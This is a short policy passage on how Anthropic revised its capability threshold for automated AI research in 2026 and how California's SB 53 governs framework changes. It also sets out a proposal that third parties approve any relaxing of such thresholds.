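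Some rewriting of capability thresholds is unavoidable. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, after people pointed out ambiguities. Under the July version, the threshold isn't met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. For example, if the rate of progress would have halved without AI tools, and the tools doubled it back to its earlier level, the threshold would not be met. This is a defensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also made the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic's board must approve such changes after consulting an independent trust, and the company publishes each one.

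California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and to explain any material change within 30 days, but it still lets them make the change. Legislators could put the thresholds into the law itself, but a definition that took Anthropic's specialists three attempts in six months would probably need correcting faster than a legislature could act. Anthropic suggests that the best arrangement is likely to be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. The company could then keep proposing better tests and definitions, but it would need someone else's agreement before relaxing them.
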